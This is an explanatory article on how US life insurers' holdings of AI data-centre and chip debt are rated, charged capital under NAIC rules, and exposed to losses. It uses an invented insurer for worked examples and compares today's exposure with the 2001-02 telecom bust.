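The formula adjusts for diversification by counting issuers. Under the NAIC's weights, an insurer with bonds from 100 issuers multiplies its charges by 1.965, and one with 1,000 issuers multiplies them by 0.947. For the $1 billion of BBB debt, the resulting charges are $29.9 million and $14.4 million respectively. Each SPV is usually a separate issuer, so Beignet and Sopaipilla would count as two, although both rely on Meta. The formula therefore treats another bond that depends on Meta as extra diversification, which moves the multiplier in the wrong direction, although one more issuer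 has little effect in a large portfolio.

On the NAIC's form, the after-tax charge is 83.2% of the pre-tax charge, so adjusting for tax would reduce the $15.2 million to about $12.7 million.

### The RBC ratio

An insurer adds up the charges on its investments and its insurance business, then reduces the total because the risks are unlikely to all cause losses at once. Regulators compare the insurer's capital with the result. The purpose is to detect insolvencies early, according to *Odomirok.19-RBC*, BattleActs' study notes for actuaries.

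Suppose Larkfield's requirement is $2 billion. With $8 billion of surplus, its *RBC ratio* is 400%. Regulators gain more powers as the ratio falls below each of four levels.

| Level | RBC ratio | Larkfield's surplus at that level | What happens below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company action | 100% | $2 billion | The insurer must file a plan to restore its capital |
| Regulatory action | 75% | $1.5 billion | The regulator must examine the insurer and order corrections |
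| Authorised control | 50% | $1 billion | The regulator may take over the insurer |
| Mandatory control | 35% | $0.7 billion | The regulator must take over the insurer |

A life insurer with a ratio between 100% and 150% may also have to file a plan if its capital is shrinking quickly. Some documents instead measure capital against the authorised control level, which doubles every ratio and would put Larkfield at 800%. Two insurers' ratios can be compared only if both use the same base.

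Larkfield would have to lose $6 billion before it fell to the first level. Insurers generally aim to stay far above that level, so a low rating ties up more capital than the charge itself. To keep its ratio at 400%, Larkfield needs $4 of capital for every $1 of charges. If its $1 billion of BBB data-centre bonds became BB, the extra $30 million charge would tie up about $121 million. If its owners want to earn 10% a year on their capital, that costs $12 million a year, or 1.2 percentage points of yield on the bonds, which gives Larkfield good reason to prefer an agency that rates the debt BBB.

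Even so, the charges are small compared with the holdings. Larkfield's $5 billion of AI infrastructure debt equals 62.5% of its surplus. If its $3 billion of hyperscalers' bonds is rated AA, its $1 billion of SPV bonds BBB- and its $1 billion of developer loans BB, the charges total $80 million, or 1% of surplus. The developer loans account for more than half of that. If the ratings are right, the low total is reasonable, because some of the world's strongest companies owe most of the money. If the developer loans should be rated B, the total is $50 million too low.

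The RBC ratio has limits even when every rating is correct. Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues at the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher write in *NAIC Report* (2026) that the NAIC revised the introduction to its RBC instructions in August to stress that the ratio is a tool for regulators and to explain its limitations better. Regulators also require life insurers to test whether their assets would generate enough cash under adverse conditions "regardless of credit ratings", according to the NAIC's April 2026 brief *State Regulatory Oversight of Private Credit and Complex Investments*.

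### How an unfinished data centre gets an investment-grade rating

An agency rates the chance that lenders will be paid on time, so debt for a half-built data centre can get a high rating if a financially strong company has promised to pay. The agency starts with the future tenant's credit and the terms of the lease, as it would for a finished building. For the period before rent begins, it also looks at who pays if the building is late or over budget. The sponsor, builder or tenant may give a *completion guarantee*, a promise to finish the work or cover the cost of doing so. At Hyperion, Meta took on most of the risk of delays and overruns, and S&P rated the bonds one notch below Meta long before the campus was complete.

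Most projects have less help from the tenant. Suppose a developer borrows $1 billion at 6% to build a data centre for a hyperscaler. Interest is $5 million a month, and the developer sets aside enough of the loan to pay that interest until six months after the planned opening. The hyperscaler can cancel the lease if the data centre opens more than nine months late.

| Delay | Interest not covered by the money set aside | The lease |
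|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Nothing | Still binding |
| 8 months | $10 million | Still binding |
| 10 months | $20 million | The hyperscaler can cancel |

The hyperscaler's credit rating may no longer help the lenders after ten months. The hyperscaler is also most likely to cancel when it needs less computing than it expected, which is probably when other companies will want less space too.

Suppose, for illustration, that over five years there is a 2% chance that the hyperscaler stops paying and a separate 4% chance that the project runs so late that the hyperscaler cancels. The chance of one or the other is about 6%, so a rating based almost entirely on the hyperscaler's credit would capture only about a third of the risk.

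A completion guarantee reduces the risk of delay, but only if the company behind it can pay. A builder might guarantee ten campuses when it could afford to cover delays at only two. If a shortage of transformers or grid connections delays all ten, the builder could not honour all its guarantees when lenders need them. The guarantee may also exclude delays that the builder cannot control, such as those caused by a utility that delivers power late.

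An investment-grade rating can still be right despite these dangers. Lenders can insist on a larger interest reserve, a fixed-price building contract or a later cancellation date, and an agency can lower its rating if they don't get them. But the agency has to estimate how much each protection reduces the risk, and those estimates are largely untested because few projects of this size have been through a downturn.

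### The NAIC's data-centre review

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the NAIC was reviewing insurers' data-centre holdings and the ratings on them. According to Lucas, who relayed the report, insurers had put money into projects that were rated investment grade while still under construction. Most of those ratings were private, although insurers must file them with the NAIC.

One of the newspaper's unnamed sources said the review would cover tenants' creditworthiness, the exit clauses in leases, and construction companies' records of delays and cost overruns. In the invented project, the review would check whether the hyperscaler could pay, whether a nine-month margin was realistic, and how often the builder had finished within that margin. The builder's record may be the most useful, because a rating report can describe a lease in detail and still rely on a schedule that the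 builder has never met on past projects.

The NAIC was more cautious, telling the newspaper that the SVO examines many types of investment, "including data centres", as part of its continuing work for state regulators. This confirms that the SVO looks at data-centre debt, but not that it has set up a special investigation or found any rating to be wrong. The NAIC has not published any findings from the review.

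### The power to override a rating

Until 1 January 2026, the NAIC had to accept an eligible rating on a filing-exempt bond even if its own analysts thought the rating was far too high. Its rules now let it challenge individual ratings, public or private, that differ from its analysts' assessment by three or more notches (Lucas incorrectly gives the threshold as more than three).

*Revised Amendment to the Purposes and Procedures Manual* (Therriault, Perlman and Kolchinsky, 2024), a draft by three NAIC officials, sets out the procedure. A March 2026 NAIC brief describes the final stages in much the same way.

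1. A state regulator or the SVO's staff identifies a rating that looks unreasonable. The SVO's credit committee can compare it with other agencies' ratings of similar debt, or check whether the bond's yield is out of line with its grade.
2. If the committee has doubts, it puts the debt under review and asks the insurers that own it for documents and their own analysis. They have 45 days to respond, or up to 90 with an extension.
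3. The SVO carries out a full analysis. It can proceed only if its own grade is at least three notches away from the agency's.
4. The insurers and the SVO present their cases to a group of state regulators, which votes in private.
5. If the group votes against the rating, the NAIC stops using it. The insurers can rely on another agency's rating if the debt has one. Otherwise, the SVO's grade sets the capital charge.

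If insurers fail to supply the documents within 90 days, the draft lets the SVO remove the rating without a vote. An insurer can ask the NAIC to restore a removed rating in a later year.

The yield check in the first step could draw attention to bonds such as Hyperion's, which yield much more than Meta's own bonds, but a higher yield does not prove that a rating is wrong.

The three-notch threshold protects insurers from disputes over small rating differences, but it also excludes some that have a large effect on the capital charge. If an agency rates $1 billion of debt BBB- and the SVO thinks it deserves BB, the gap is only two notches, so the SVO cannot override the rating and the charge stays at $22 million instead of rising to $45 million. A three-notch gap between A- and BBB- can go to a vote, although it changes the charge on the same amount of debt by only about $12 million.

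Insurers may also be able to replace a rejected rating. The draft lets them use an eligible rating that another agency gives the debt during or after the challenge. Regulators could challenge that rating too, but would need to start another review.

The NAIC formally had the power before it could use it, because it first had to upgrade its software. In June, KBRA's *Private Credit* described the start as delayed. According to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), the working group's chair said at the group's 13 August meeting that the process was operational.

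There is no public evidence that the NAIC has overridden a rating on a data-centre deal. A challenge might not be visible yet, because one that began in mid-August could have been waiting for documents until mid-November. The NAIC publishes a summary within 45 days of removing a rating, but Mondaq's *NAIC committee adopts new procedures allowing discretion on rated securities* reports that the summary leaves out anything identifying the security or the agency. The SVO's director reports on such cases each year at the NAIC's spring meeting, so the first report to cover 2026 is due in 2027.

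Under the draft rules, a bond whose rating the NAIC has removed is marked "ER" in the insurer's list of investments, but a review still in progress is not shown. When insurers file their 2026 statements, anyone with a list of data-centre issuers could look for that symbol to see whether the NAIC has removed the ratings of any of those issuers' bonds.

A security breach in June showed how much the NAIC still depends on rating agencies. An intruder got into NAIC systems that held ratings data, and Baysinger and colleagues report that some agencies then stopped sending their ratings. The NAIC had to suspend new designations based on those ratings. The outage began on 17 June, and the data feeds were working again by 6 August. Regulators extended the filing deadlines for private ratings to compensate.

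### The dispute over private letter ratings

An insurer must normally send the SVO a report explaining each private letter rating, but S&P Global notes that these reports remain confidential. Apollo has voluntarily told investors which agencies rate Athene's private debt, but Athene's public filings don't include this information. Outside analysts can criticise a public rating on a Microsoft bond, but they may not know that a private rating on a developer's loan exists.

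The SVO has received many more of these ratings in recent years. They made up 25% of the filings the NAIC reviewed in 2023 (3,879 of 15,549) and 42% in 2024 (8,229 of 19,443), according to *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) by the Structured Finance Association, an industry body. Citing the Securities and Exchange Commission, the association also reports that small and mid-sized agencies, including Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use.

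Critics' best-known evidence comes from NAIC analysts, who studied 109 securities with both a private rating and an SVO designation. The private rating was 2.74 notches higher on average. The gap was 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones, according to The DESK's *Ratings agencies spar in private ratings legitimacy debacle*. For 17 securities, the private rating was investment grade but the SVO designation was not.

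For a $1 billion data-centre loan, a gap of three notches between BBB and BB would save the insurer $30 million in charges. But the study's average can't simply be applied to all private ratings, because the securities were not a random sample. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) explains that insurers had originally obtained SVO designations for them and later replaced those with private ratings. An insurer has little reason to pay for a second rating it expects to be lower. If Larkfield sought private ratings only for the bonds most likely to get a higher grade, the average gap would be wide even if the agencies were no more generous than the SVO across all bonds.

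The sample shows that when insurers can choose between assessments, their required capital depends partly on which assessor they pick. This is a problem for regulators whether the agencies or the SVO are right about the bonds.

In May 2025 the NAIC took the study off its website. The NAIC (2025) said the report needed more editorial work to clarify the analysis and that readers might misconstrue the information. It did not say that the 2.74-notch figure was wrong. The withdrawal is a good reason not to treat the figure as official, but it is not evidence that private ratings are accurate.

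The Columbia paper on ratings and market discipline found that insurers later wrote down privately rated bonds more often than publicly rated ones with the same NAIC designation, although agencies downgraded the private ones less often. This is stronger evidence than the NAIC's study because it uses what happened to the bonds instead of comparing two opinions. However, the paper covers private ratings in general, and KBRA disputes its methods.

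In its research on the NAIC's new power, KBRA argues that the effect of an override would vary by security, and that a higher capital charge is not an economic loss. The second point is correct. If the SVO cut Larkfield's $1 billion of developer loans from BBB to BB, the developers would still owe the same money and Larkfield's surplus would not change, but Larkfield would have less capital above the required amount. However, KBRA earns fees from private ratings, so it has a clear interest in the dispute.

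Defenders also have some evidence about the insurers themselves. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2026) found that insurers with more private debt were not financially weaker than others, and that an insurer's estimated risk of insolvency did not rise when it increased its private debt. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats private credit as a sign of weakness, but it doesn't settle whether the ratings are too high, because an insurer with plenty of capital can own overrated bonds and remain strong for years.

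The evidence that some private ratings are too generous is currently stronger than the evidence that most are. No published study has examined private ratings on data-centre debt separately, so the size of any error in those ratings is unknown.

The NAIC is also developing checks on the agencies themselves. Baysinger and colleagues describe a May 2026 proposal for the NAIC to look for agencies or types of debt with unusual ratings and test them in detail. An agency that kept producing inconsistent ratings could lose its place on the NAIC's approved list. Beinsure's *NAIC tightens oversight of private credit and insurer investments* (2026) lists milder responses, such as changing how an agency's ratings convert into designations. For example, if bonds that one agency rated BBB performed like bonds that other agencies rated BB, the NAIC could convert that agency's BBB ratings to 3.B without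 reviewing every bond.

Interested parties replied that agencies should be free to use different methods and that the Securities and Exchange Commission already regulates them. They also warned that removing an agency could disrupt the market, since many bonds might need new ratings at once. The working group said it did not intend to dictate agencies' methods and asked for a revised proposal. Eight agencies currently supply ratings to the NAIC. Under the proposal, agencies the NAIC already accepts would keep provisional approval for 36 months after the checks begin.

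Some errors in designations arise in insurers' filings rather than at rating agencies. NAIC staff checked investments outside the main bond list for which insurers had claimed a lower capital charge based on an SVO designation. In the 2025 filings, 57% of these investments either had no SVO designation or were reported with a better one than the SVO had given. That is a share of the number of investments, not their dollar value, so the missing capital may be small.

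### New charges for structured debt

In August 2026 the NAIC adopted new capital charges for *collateralised loan obligations* (CLOs), which bundle company loans and sell investors layers of the bundle, and for similar packages of bonds and other debts. The new charges apply from the end of 2026. Regulators wanted to stop insurers from reducing their required capital just by packaging loans. Under the previous rules, a layer of a CLO had the same charge as an ordinary bond with the same rating, although a loss that is small relative to the whole package can wipe out a thin layer.

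| Rating | Ordinary bond | CLO layer |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.158% | 0.036% |
| A | 0.816% | 0.168% |
| BBB | 1.523% | 3.245% |
| BB | 4.537% | 25.156% |
| B | 9.535% | 42.308% |
| In or near default | 30% | 92.56% |

The CLO figures come from the NAIC's May proposal, which it adopted with modifications. Baysinger and colleagues give the same charges for the top and bottom grades in the final version. Thin layers rated BBB- or lower carry an additional charge of 11.77% if the CLO contains large corporate loans that banks have sold to many investors. The unrated bottom layer, which takes losses first, keeps its existing charge of 45%.

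The effect on an insurer depends on which layers it owns. In the earlier example, a $1 billion package consists of 75% A notes, 10% BBB, 5% BB and 10% equity. If it counts as a CLO, the charge on the A notes falls from $6.1 million to $1.3 million, while the charge on the BB notes rises from $2.3 million to $12.6 million. An insurer that owns the entire package would need about $62 million of capital instead of $55 million. If the underlying loans were rated B, owning them directly would require $95 million, so packaging would still reduce the capital requirement, though by less than before.

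Most AI infrastructure debt is outside these rules. A bond repaid from data-centre rents is an asset-backed security but not a CLO, so an insurer still applies the ordinary bond charge for its rating. That could change because, according to Debevoise's *NAIC 2026 Summer National Meeting* (2026), a working group plans to look for other asset-backed securities similar enough to CLOs to use the same charges. If it included data-centre securities, the charge on $1 billion of BB notes would rise from $45 million to $252 million, while the charge on A notes would fall.

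There are good arguments against treating data-centre securities and CLOs alike. A CLO typically holds loans to many companies, while a data-centre security may depend on three tenants. The data-centre security's senior notes might warrant a higher charge than a CLO's, because a single tenant's failure could do more damage. Long leases to strong companies could justify a lower charge on the junior notes. St. Clair (2026) reports in *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* that life insurers had already pushed back by late October against a proposed change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities.

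Regulators are also reconsidering which asset-backed securities count as bonds. Under a proposal that was open for comment until 2 October, an insurer could not classify an asset-backed security as a bond if its notes lasted much longer than the assets behind them and repayment depended heavily on reinvestment. For example, if five-year chip loans back 15-year notes, the manager must reinvest the repayments for another ten years, and the noteholders depend on the manager choosing good investments. An investment that does not meet the bond definition must go through a separate NAIC assessment or take a higher capital charge. Debevoise expects a later project on how insurers report feeder funds and other kinds of lending to funds.

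The NAIC has adopted a change to the capital charge for collateral loans that takes effect at the end of 2027. The charge will depend on the quality of the collateral, and an independent party must verify the collateral's value. If Larkfield lends $60 million to a fund against a $100 million stake in unfinished data centres, it will no longer be able to base its charge on the loan alone.

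## How a loss on AI debt would reach an insurer

A "loss" on AI infrastructure debt in a news report might mean a fall in market price, a forced sale, a downgrade or a default, and these affect an insurer differently. If the market price of a data-centre bond falls by 15%, the surplus of Larkfield Life, the invented insurer, usually stays the same. If Larkfield has to sell at that price, it loses the 15% for good. A downgrade costs it nothing at first, but a default can cost a great deal.

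### Price falls, downgrades, defaults and forced sales

State accounting rules let a life insurer carry most of its bonds at *amortised cost*, the purchase price adjusted gradually towards the repayment amount. If Larkfield pays $960 million for bonds that will repay $1 billion in ten years, it raises their value in its accounts by about $4 million a year, regardless of their market price. The reasoning is that an insurer holding the bonds until they mature will collect the $1 billion, so the market price before then doesn't matter to it.

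The table applies each event separately to $1 billion of BBB- bonds that Larkfield carries at full value, before tax.

| Event | Surplus | Capital charge on the bonds |
|---|---|---|
| The market price falls to 85 cents on the dollar | No change | No change |
| An agency cuts the rating to BB | No change | Rises from $22 million to $45 million |
| The borrower defaults and the bonds trade at 60 cents | Falls by $400 million | Rises to $180 million |
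| Larkfield has to sell at 85 cents | Falls by $150 million | Falls to zero |

In the last row the borrower may later repay every dollar, but to the new owner.

A bond write-down directly reduces an insurer's net income, capital and surplus, according to PwC's *Implications of private asset volatility for US life insurers*. An ordinary bond is written down to its market price, which after bad news can be lower than what lenders eventually recover, so the first loss an insurer reports may be larger than the final one. Life insurers also build up an *asset valuation reserve*, which absorbs some credit losses before they reduce surplus. The calculations for Larkfield leave out this reserve.

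Managers must judge when to write a bond down, and they can be slow to do it. In April 2003, after two bad years for corporate bonds, Moody's found that most US life insurers were still highly creditworthy but that many were carrying substantial "unrecognized credit losses", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Rating Agency* (2003). Delay is easier with private debt because it has no daily price. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), an academic stress test of rapid AI adoption, points out that private credit funds typically report model-based valuations 60 to 90 days late. In a crisis, public bond prices can fall months before the funds' valuations do.

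Listed insurers also publish accounts under different rules, in which more market movements affect reported profit. Recamara writes that at ten large North American life insurers in early 2026, falls in the market value of investments and hedges kept reported net income below adjusted earnings, yet capital stayed strong even at companies that recorded a net loss. An insurer may therefore report a quarterly loss because prices fell, even if none of its investments defaulted.

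Under the capital rules, a downgrade can raise the capital an insurer must hold even if every borrower is still paying. If agencies cut Larkfield's $1 billion of SPV bonds from BBB- to BB and its $1 billion of developer loans from BB to B, its required capital would rise by about $74 million and its RBC ratio would fall from 400% to about 386%.

### What could make borrowers default

The whole company owes the money on a hyperscaler's ordinary bond, so the usual causes of a project's failure do not directly threaten it. Other AI infrastructure debt is more exposed to them.

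| Cause | Most exposed debt | Main protection for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant fails or does not renew | SPV bonds; securities backed by rents or mortgages | Guarantees, cash reserves and the building's value to another tenant |
| Construction runs late or over budget | Construction loans; developers' high-yield bonds | A completion guarantee, a fixed-price contract and money set aside for interest |
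| Chips lose value faster than the borrower repays | Loans secured on chips | Equity, fast repayment and residual value guarantees |
| The borrower cannot refinance | Construction loans; high-yield bonds; securities backed by rents | Low debt relative to the rent and a right to extend |

**Tenants.** Suppose a data centre brings in $100 million a year in rent and its owner pays lenders $75 million. The tenant leaves, the building stands empty for a year, and the next tenant pays 30% less. The owner is $75 million short in the empty year and $5 million short every year after that. A guarantee like Meta's at Hyperion might cover the whole shortfall. A developer with an unrated tenant may have only a few months of payments in reserve, and would probably default. But lenders who accepted the lower rent would still collect $70 million of the $75 million they were owed each year. They would lose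 far more if they rushed to sell the building while it was empty.

**Construction.** If a data centre opens late, the tenant may have the right to cancel the lease. A cost overrun can stop the work altogether. If a developer has put $200 million into a $1 billion campus and borrowed the rest, a 25% overrun requires another $250 million. Without a guarantor, the lenders must either put in more money or take over a building that cannot yet earn rent.

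**Chips.** A lender's potential loss depends as much on how fast the borrower repays as on how fast the chips lose value. In the next table, a company borrows $650 million to buy $1 billion of chips that lose 40% of their remaining value each year.

| End of year | Value of the chips | Debt, repaid evenly over five years | Debt, all due after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 million | $520 million | $650 million |
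| 2 | $360 million | $390 million | $650 million |
| 3 | $216 million | $260 million | $650 million |
| 4 | $130 million | $130 million | $650 million |

If the loan is repaid evenly, the debt never exceeds the chips' value by more than $44 million. If the whole loan is due at the end, the gap reaches $520 million after four years. Either way, the lender loses money only if the borrower also stops paying, so a long contract between the borrower and a creditworthy customer can make up for poor collateral.

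**Refinancing.** A borrower whose tenant has never missed a payment can still default if it cannot refinance its debt. If a data centre earns $80 million a year after costs and lenders want that income to be at least 1.3 times the interest, it can support about $1.03 billion of debt at an interest rate of 6%, but only $769 million at 8%. At the higher rate, an owner with $1 billion falling due would have to find $231 million or ask for more time. Securities with an anticipated repayment date include that extra time in their terms.

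A fall in demand for computing would bring several of these problems at once. Tenants would leave, used chips would sell for less, and new lenders would hesitate. Construction delays, however, are most likely in a boom, when developers compete for the same transformers and electricians.

### The sums for a $5 billion holding

Larkfield has $5 billion of AI infrastructure debt and $8 billion of surplus. Its loss depends on how much of the debt defaults and how much of the defaulted amount it recovers.

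| Share that defaults | Share of that recovered | Loss | Loss as a share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | $0.4 billion | 5% |
| 20% | 30% | $0.7 billion | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | $1.25 billion | 16% |
| 100% | 50% | $2.5 billion | 31% |

The loss in the first row is about half of Larkfield's yearly profit before tax, and the loss in the third row is about 18 months of that profit. Larkfield would also stop receiving interest on the defaulted debt while still owing interest to the customers whose money it had invested.

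Hyperscalers owe $3 billion of the $5 billion directly. A 20% default could consist of all the developer loans alone. For half the holding to default, all the developer loans and SPV bonds would have to fail, as well as $500 million of hyperscalers' own bonds. That would be a much worse event than a slump in data-centre property. An insurer with $5 billion of developer loans and no hyperscaler bonds could reach the third row without any hyperscaler missing a payment.

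Capital rules magnify the effect because a defaulted bond's remaining value carries a 30% capital charge. Before the formula's adjustments, the loss in the first row would reduce Larkfield's RBC ratio from 400% to about 356%, and the loss in the third row would reduce it to about 293%. Neither drop would allow regulators to intervene, but either might lead Larkfield to sell fewer annuities, pay its owners less or ask them for money.

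By the same method, an insurer whose holding equals 105% of surplus, the figure Barclays gave for Athene's digital infrastructure, would have to lose about 95% of the holding to exhaust its surplus. Lenders rarely lose that much even on a single defaulted loan with collateral, let alone on a whole portfolio. But much smaller losses would put the insurer in difficulty. If its RBC ratio started at 400%, a 24% loss on the holding would reduce it to 300%, and a 71% loss would reduce it to 100%, where the insurer must file a plan with its regulator. With the additional charges on defaulted bonds, smaller losses would be enough to reach either level. Rating agencies, sales agents and customers would probably react well before the regulator had to.

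### Losses elsewhere in an AI slump

An insurer with AI infrastructure debt usually owns other assets that depend on AI. The European Central Bank warned in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that disappointing news about AI adoption could hurt expected profits and spill over into other types of asset and other countries. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), an academic paper on whether AI is in a bubble, describes how hyperscalers' spending supports the revenue of construction firms and of companies that make chips, memory, networking and power equipment. Insurers own bonds from many such companies.

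A fall in share prices would reduce an insurer's surplus fastest because insurers generally carry shares, unlike bonds, at market value. If Larkfield owned $1 billion of shares and they fell by 40%, its surplus would drop by $0.4 billion. It would lose the same amount if a fifth of its AI infrastructure debt defaulted and it recovered 60% of what it was owed.

Some AI-related losses would tend not to occur together. PYMNTS's *Insurance Sector's Private Credit Ties Has Investors Concerned* (April 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that investors were pulling money out of private credit funds, partly because the funds had lent to businesses that AI might disrupt. The worry spread to insurers, whose shares trailed the wider market and whose bonds were among the weakest in the US investment-grade index. *Abundant Intelligence* similarly treats job losses from AI as a shock that could hit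 many otherwise unrelated private loans at once. But both dangers arise when AI works well, and data centres would probably be full in that case. An insurer would lose on both these private loans and data-centre debt only in a less likely combination of events, for instance if AI displaced software companies while more efficient models left older chips idle.

The April episode also shows that an insurer's own bonds and shares can fall in price before it has lost anything on its investments. Lower prices make it more expensive for the insurer to raise the capital it would need after a real loss.

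### Surrenders and assets that are hard to sell

An annuity customer who takes the money out early *surrenders* the contract. Suppose Larkfield's customers withdraw $4 billion in a few months and it has no spare cash. If its public bonds trade 10% below their value in its accounts, it has to sell bonds valued there at $4.44 billion to raise the $4 billion, and loses $0.44 billion. A 5% surrender charge would offset about half of the loss. The accounting rules may let Larkfield spread some of the loss over later years, but it has to raise the cash immediately.

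To meet withdrawals, the insurer would sell the bonds that were easy to sell. Its developer loans would then make up a slightly larger part of a smaller portfolio, and a second wave of withdrawals would be harder to meet. According to the Federal Reserve, life insurers have steadily increased their investments in risky and illiquid assets over the past decade. An insurer that sold private loans in a hurry might have to accept much less than they were worth, particularly if the likely buyers were other insurers with the same loans.

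An AI slump would not necessarily cause surrenders. Interest rates often fall in a downturn, which gives someone whose annuity guarantees 5% a reason to keep it. The danger is greater if long-term rates rise while AI debt is going bad, or if customers come to doubt a particular insurer.

Some of insurers' funding comes from professional investors, who may react faster than retired savers. An SPV sells these investors *funding-agreement-backed notes* and puts the money into a contract with the insurer that works much like an annuity. Insurers raised $81 billion this way in 2025, according to *US Insurance Outlook ’26* (Esterov and Chen, 2026). Most of these investors cannot ask for their money back before a set date, but they can refuse to buy new notes when the old ones mature. The Fed's November 2025 report included such securities among types of funding that have come under stress before,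 according to NOLHGA (2025), the national organisation of state guaranty associations. The May 2026 edition of the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) reported that life insurers' nontraditional liabilities, which include these notes, had grown but were still small relative to general account assets.

### Borrowing from the Federal Home Loan Banks

An insurer that needs cash may be able to borrow against its bonds instead of selling them. The Federal Home Loan Banks are government-sponsored lenders owned by their members, which include insurers and ordinary banks. A member buys shares in its regional bank, pledges collateral such as mortgages and Treasuries, and borrows at a low rate.

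Some insurers keep these loans for emergencies, while others borrow in normal times and invest the money at a higher yield, as they would an annuity customer's premium. Suppose Larkfield can borrow up to $6 billion and faces the $4 billion of withdrawals. If it has already used 40% of its limit, as traditional life insurers had on average in 2025, it can borrow another $3.6 billion and sell very few bonds. If it has used 97%, as Delaware Life had, it can borrow only $0.2 billion.

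Heavy borrowing causes other problems when markets fall. The lender can ask for more collateral if the pledged assets lose value, and Larkfield cannot sell a pledged asset until it repays the loan or pledges something else. A half-built data centre is poor collateral for such a loan, so an insurer with many developer loans would have to pledge its better assets, the ones it would want to sell to pay customers.

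Losses can also return to the insurer through reinsurance if a sidecar runs out of money. Berry reports that the NAIC requires stress tests of offshore reinsurers and of *captives*, reinsurers that an insurer owns.

### What stress tests have found

The most relevant test covers private credit in general. In April 2026 S&P Global Ratings applied five scenarios to 57 life insurers, which make up 95% of those it rates in North America. In the worst scenario, private credit defaults had roughly twice the impact of the 2007–09 financial crisis. Only two insurers might have been downgraded under it, and about half saw no meaningful effect on their capital (Kozlowski, 2026, *Life insurers’ capital buffers could withstand severe private credit stress, S&P finds*). S&P expected the other four scenarios to leave ratings unchanged.

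This is good evidence that the industry could survive a severe but broad wave of defaults in private credit. Privately rated or privately placed bonds made up 10.5% of the 57 insurers' bonds, a smaller share than in some other counts of private debt, and just under 20% at insurers with private-equity links. The evidence is less reassuring about data centres, because an AI slump would concentrate defaults among borrowers with the same few tenants instead of spreading them across many industries. An insurer could also have an average amount of private credit but an unusually large part of it in data centres.

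S&P also tested a hypothetical UK insurer that takes over company pension schemes, this time treating infrastructure separately. S&P applied the credit shock of 2001–02 to infrastructure and residential assets, and a 20% fall in property values to a type of mortgage for older homeowners, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *UK insurers “resilient” under stress despite growing private credit allocations* (2026). The rest of the private credit took a shock like that of 2007–09. Private Equity Wire reports that the insurer had about 12% of its portfolio in investment-grade private credit and still had enough capital after the test. S&P found "significant resilience" and then ran two more extreme scenarios, one of which assumed lower ratings for the assets the insurer had rated itself.

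The UK result applies only partly to the US. A pensioner whose scheme has moved to an insurer generally cannot cash in the pension, so the insurer faces far fewer surrenders than a US annuity company. Private Equity Wire notes that having to sell large holdings could still be a problem for UK insurers. Forced sales would be a greater danger in the US, where customers can surrender their policies.

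A figure from analysts at the investment bank Keefe, Bruyette & Woods (KBW) is easier to apply to Larkfield. They follow 16 large listed life and annuity companies, and in April 2025 they estimated that a two-year wave of defaults like that of the early 2000s or 2007–09 could cost 7% to 10% of statutory capital. Defaults and downgrades together could use up about a year of the industry's free cash flow. The analysts thought insurers could generally rebuild their capital by temporarily suspending share buybacks, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Big Annuity Issuers Can Handle a Rough Rollercoaster, Analysts Predict* (2025).

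For Larkfield, a loss of 7% to 10% of surplus would be $560 million to $800 million across its entire portfolio. If a fifth of its AI infrastructure debt defaulted and it recovered only 30%, it would lose $700 million on that debt. A bad outcome in one sector could therefore cost Larkfield as much as a recession normally would, and a recession might happen at the same time. KBW's main stress test that month assumed a 15% fall in share prices, lower investment income and fewer buybacks, but no defaults. Under those assumptions, expected 2026 operating earnings fell by about 14% on average.

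ICLE found that an insurer's estimated risk of insolvency does not rise with its private debt. Private credit, as ICLE defines it, was about 6% of life insurers' general-account assets in 2025. ICLE estimated insolvency risk using a statistical model of past insurer failures, built on financial ratios, leverage and profitability. The model can detect only the warning signs that preceded those failures, and no US life insurer has yet failed because of data-centre loans.

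None of these tests isolates AI infrastructure debt, and the Fed has not published an estimate of how much life insurers would lose if AI fell short of expectations. One Fed official quoted in Treasury Today said that if AI companies borrow much more, losses could be larger when sentiment changes. Governor Lisa Cook, also quoted there, said private credit was not itself an underlying risk, but that its links with leveraged firms create more ways for unexpected losses to spread.

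### The telecom bust of 2001–02

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for traffic that took years to arrive. Many defaulted in 2001 and 2002. The Fed discussed the comparison with today's data centres in its November 2026 report. According to 樊, the Fed thinks the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the telecom cycle.

Life insurers were also among the main buyers of corporate bonds then. Moody's added up the losses of the US life insurers it rated, and ThinkAdvisor's *Moody's* (2003) reports the figures.

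| Bond losses | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $8.9 billion | $15.4 billion |
| Share of statutory capital, all insurers | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Share of capital, worst-hit quarter of insurers | At least 6.9% | At least 11% |
| Share of capital, worst-hit insurer | 27.2% | 46.6% |

Over the two years, losses came to about 11.5% of capital. That figure covers every kind of bond, including those of the energy trader Enron, so telecoms accounted for only part of it. One insurer did far worse than the average, losing nearly half its capital in a single year.

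The collapse of the telephone company WorldCom is the closest parallel to the failure of one large AI borrower. Life insurers had $5.3 billion of exposure to WorldCom, which had about $30 billion of debt. That is a share of roughly 18%, although Moody's warned that the two figures were not directly comparable. Barclays estimates that life insurers hold a similar share, 15%, of public data-centre credit. Moody's expected lenders to recover less on telecom bonds than they usually did on unsecured bonds, but it could not identify any US life insurer whose WorldCom losses would cause credit concerns, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Moody's Says Worldcom Woes Have Limited Credit Impact On Insurers* (2002). Even if insurers had recovered nothing, they would have lost only about 2.5% of the capital implied by Moody's figures.

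AIG had the largest WorldCom holding, $415 million, followed by Prudential Financial with $321 million. Moody's was more worried about six small companies that had over 10% of their capital in WorldCom and might have needed outside money. All six belonged to much larger groups that could provide it. The owner of a small annuity company today might have less money to spare.

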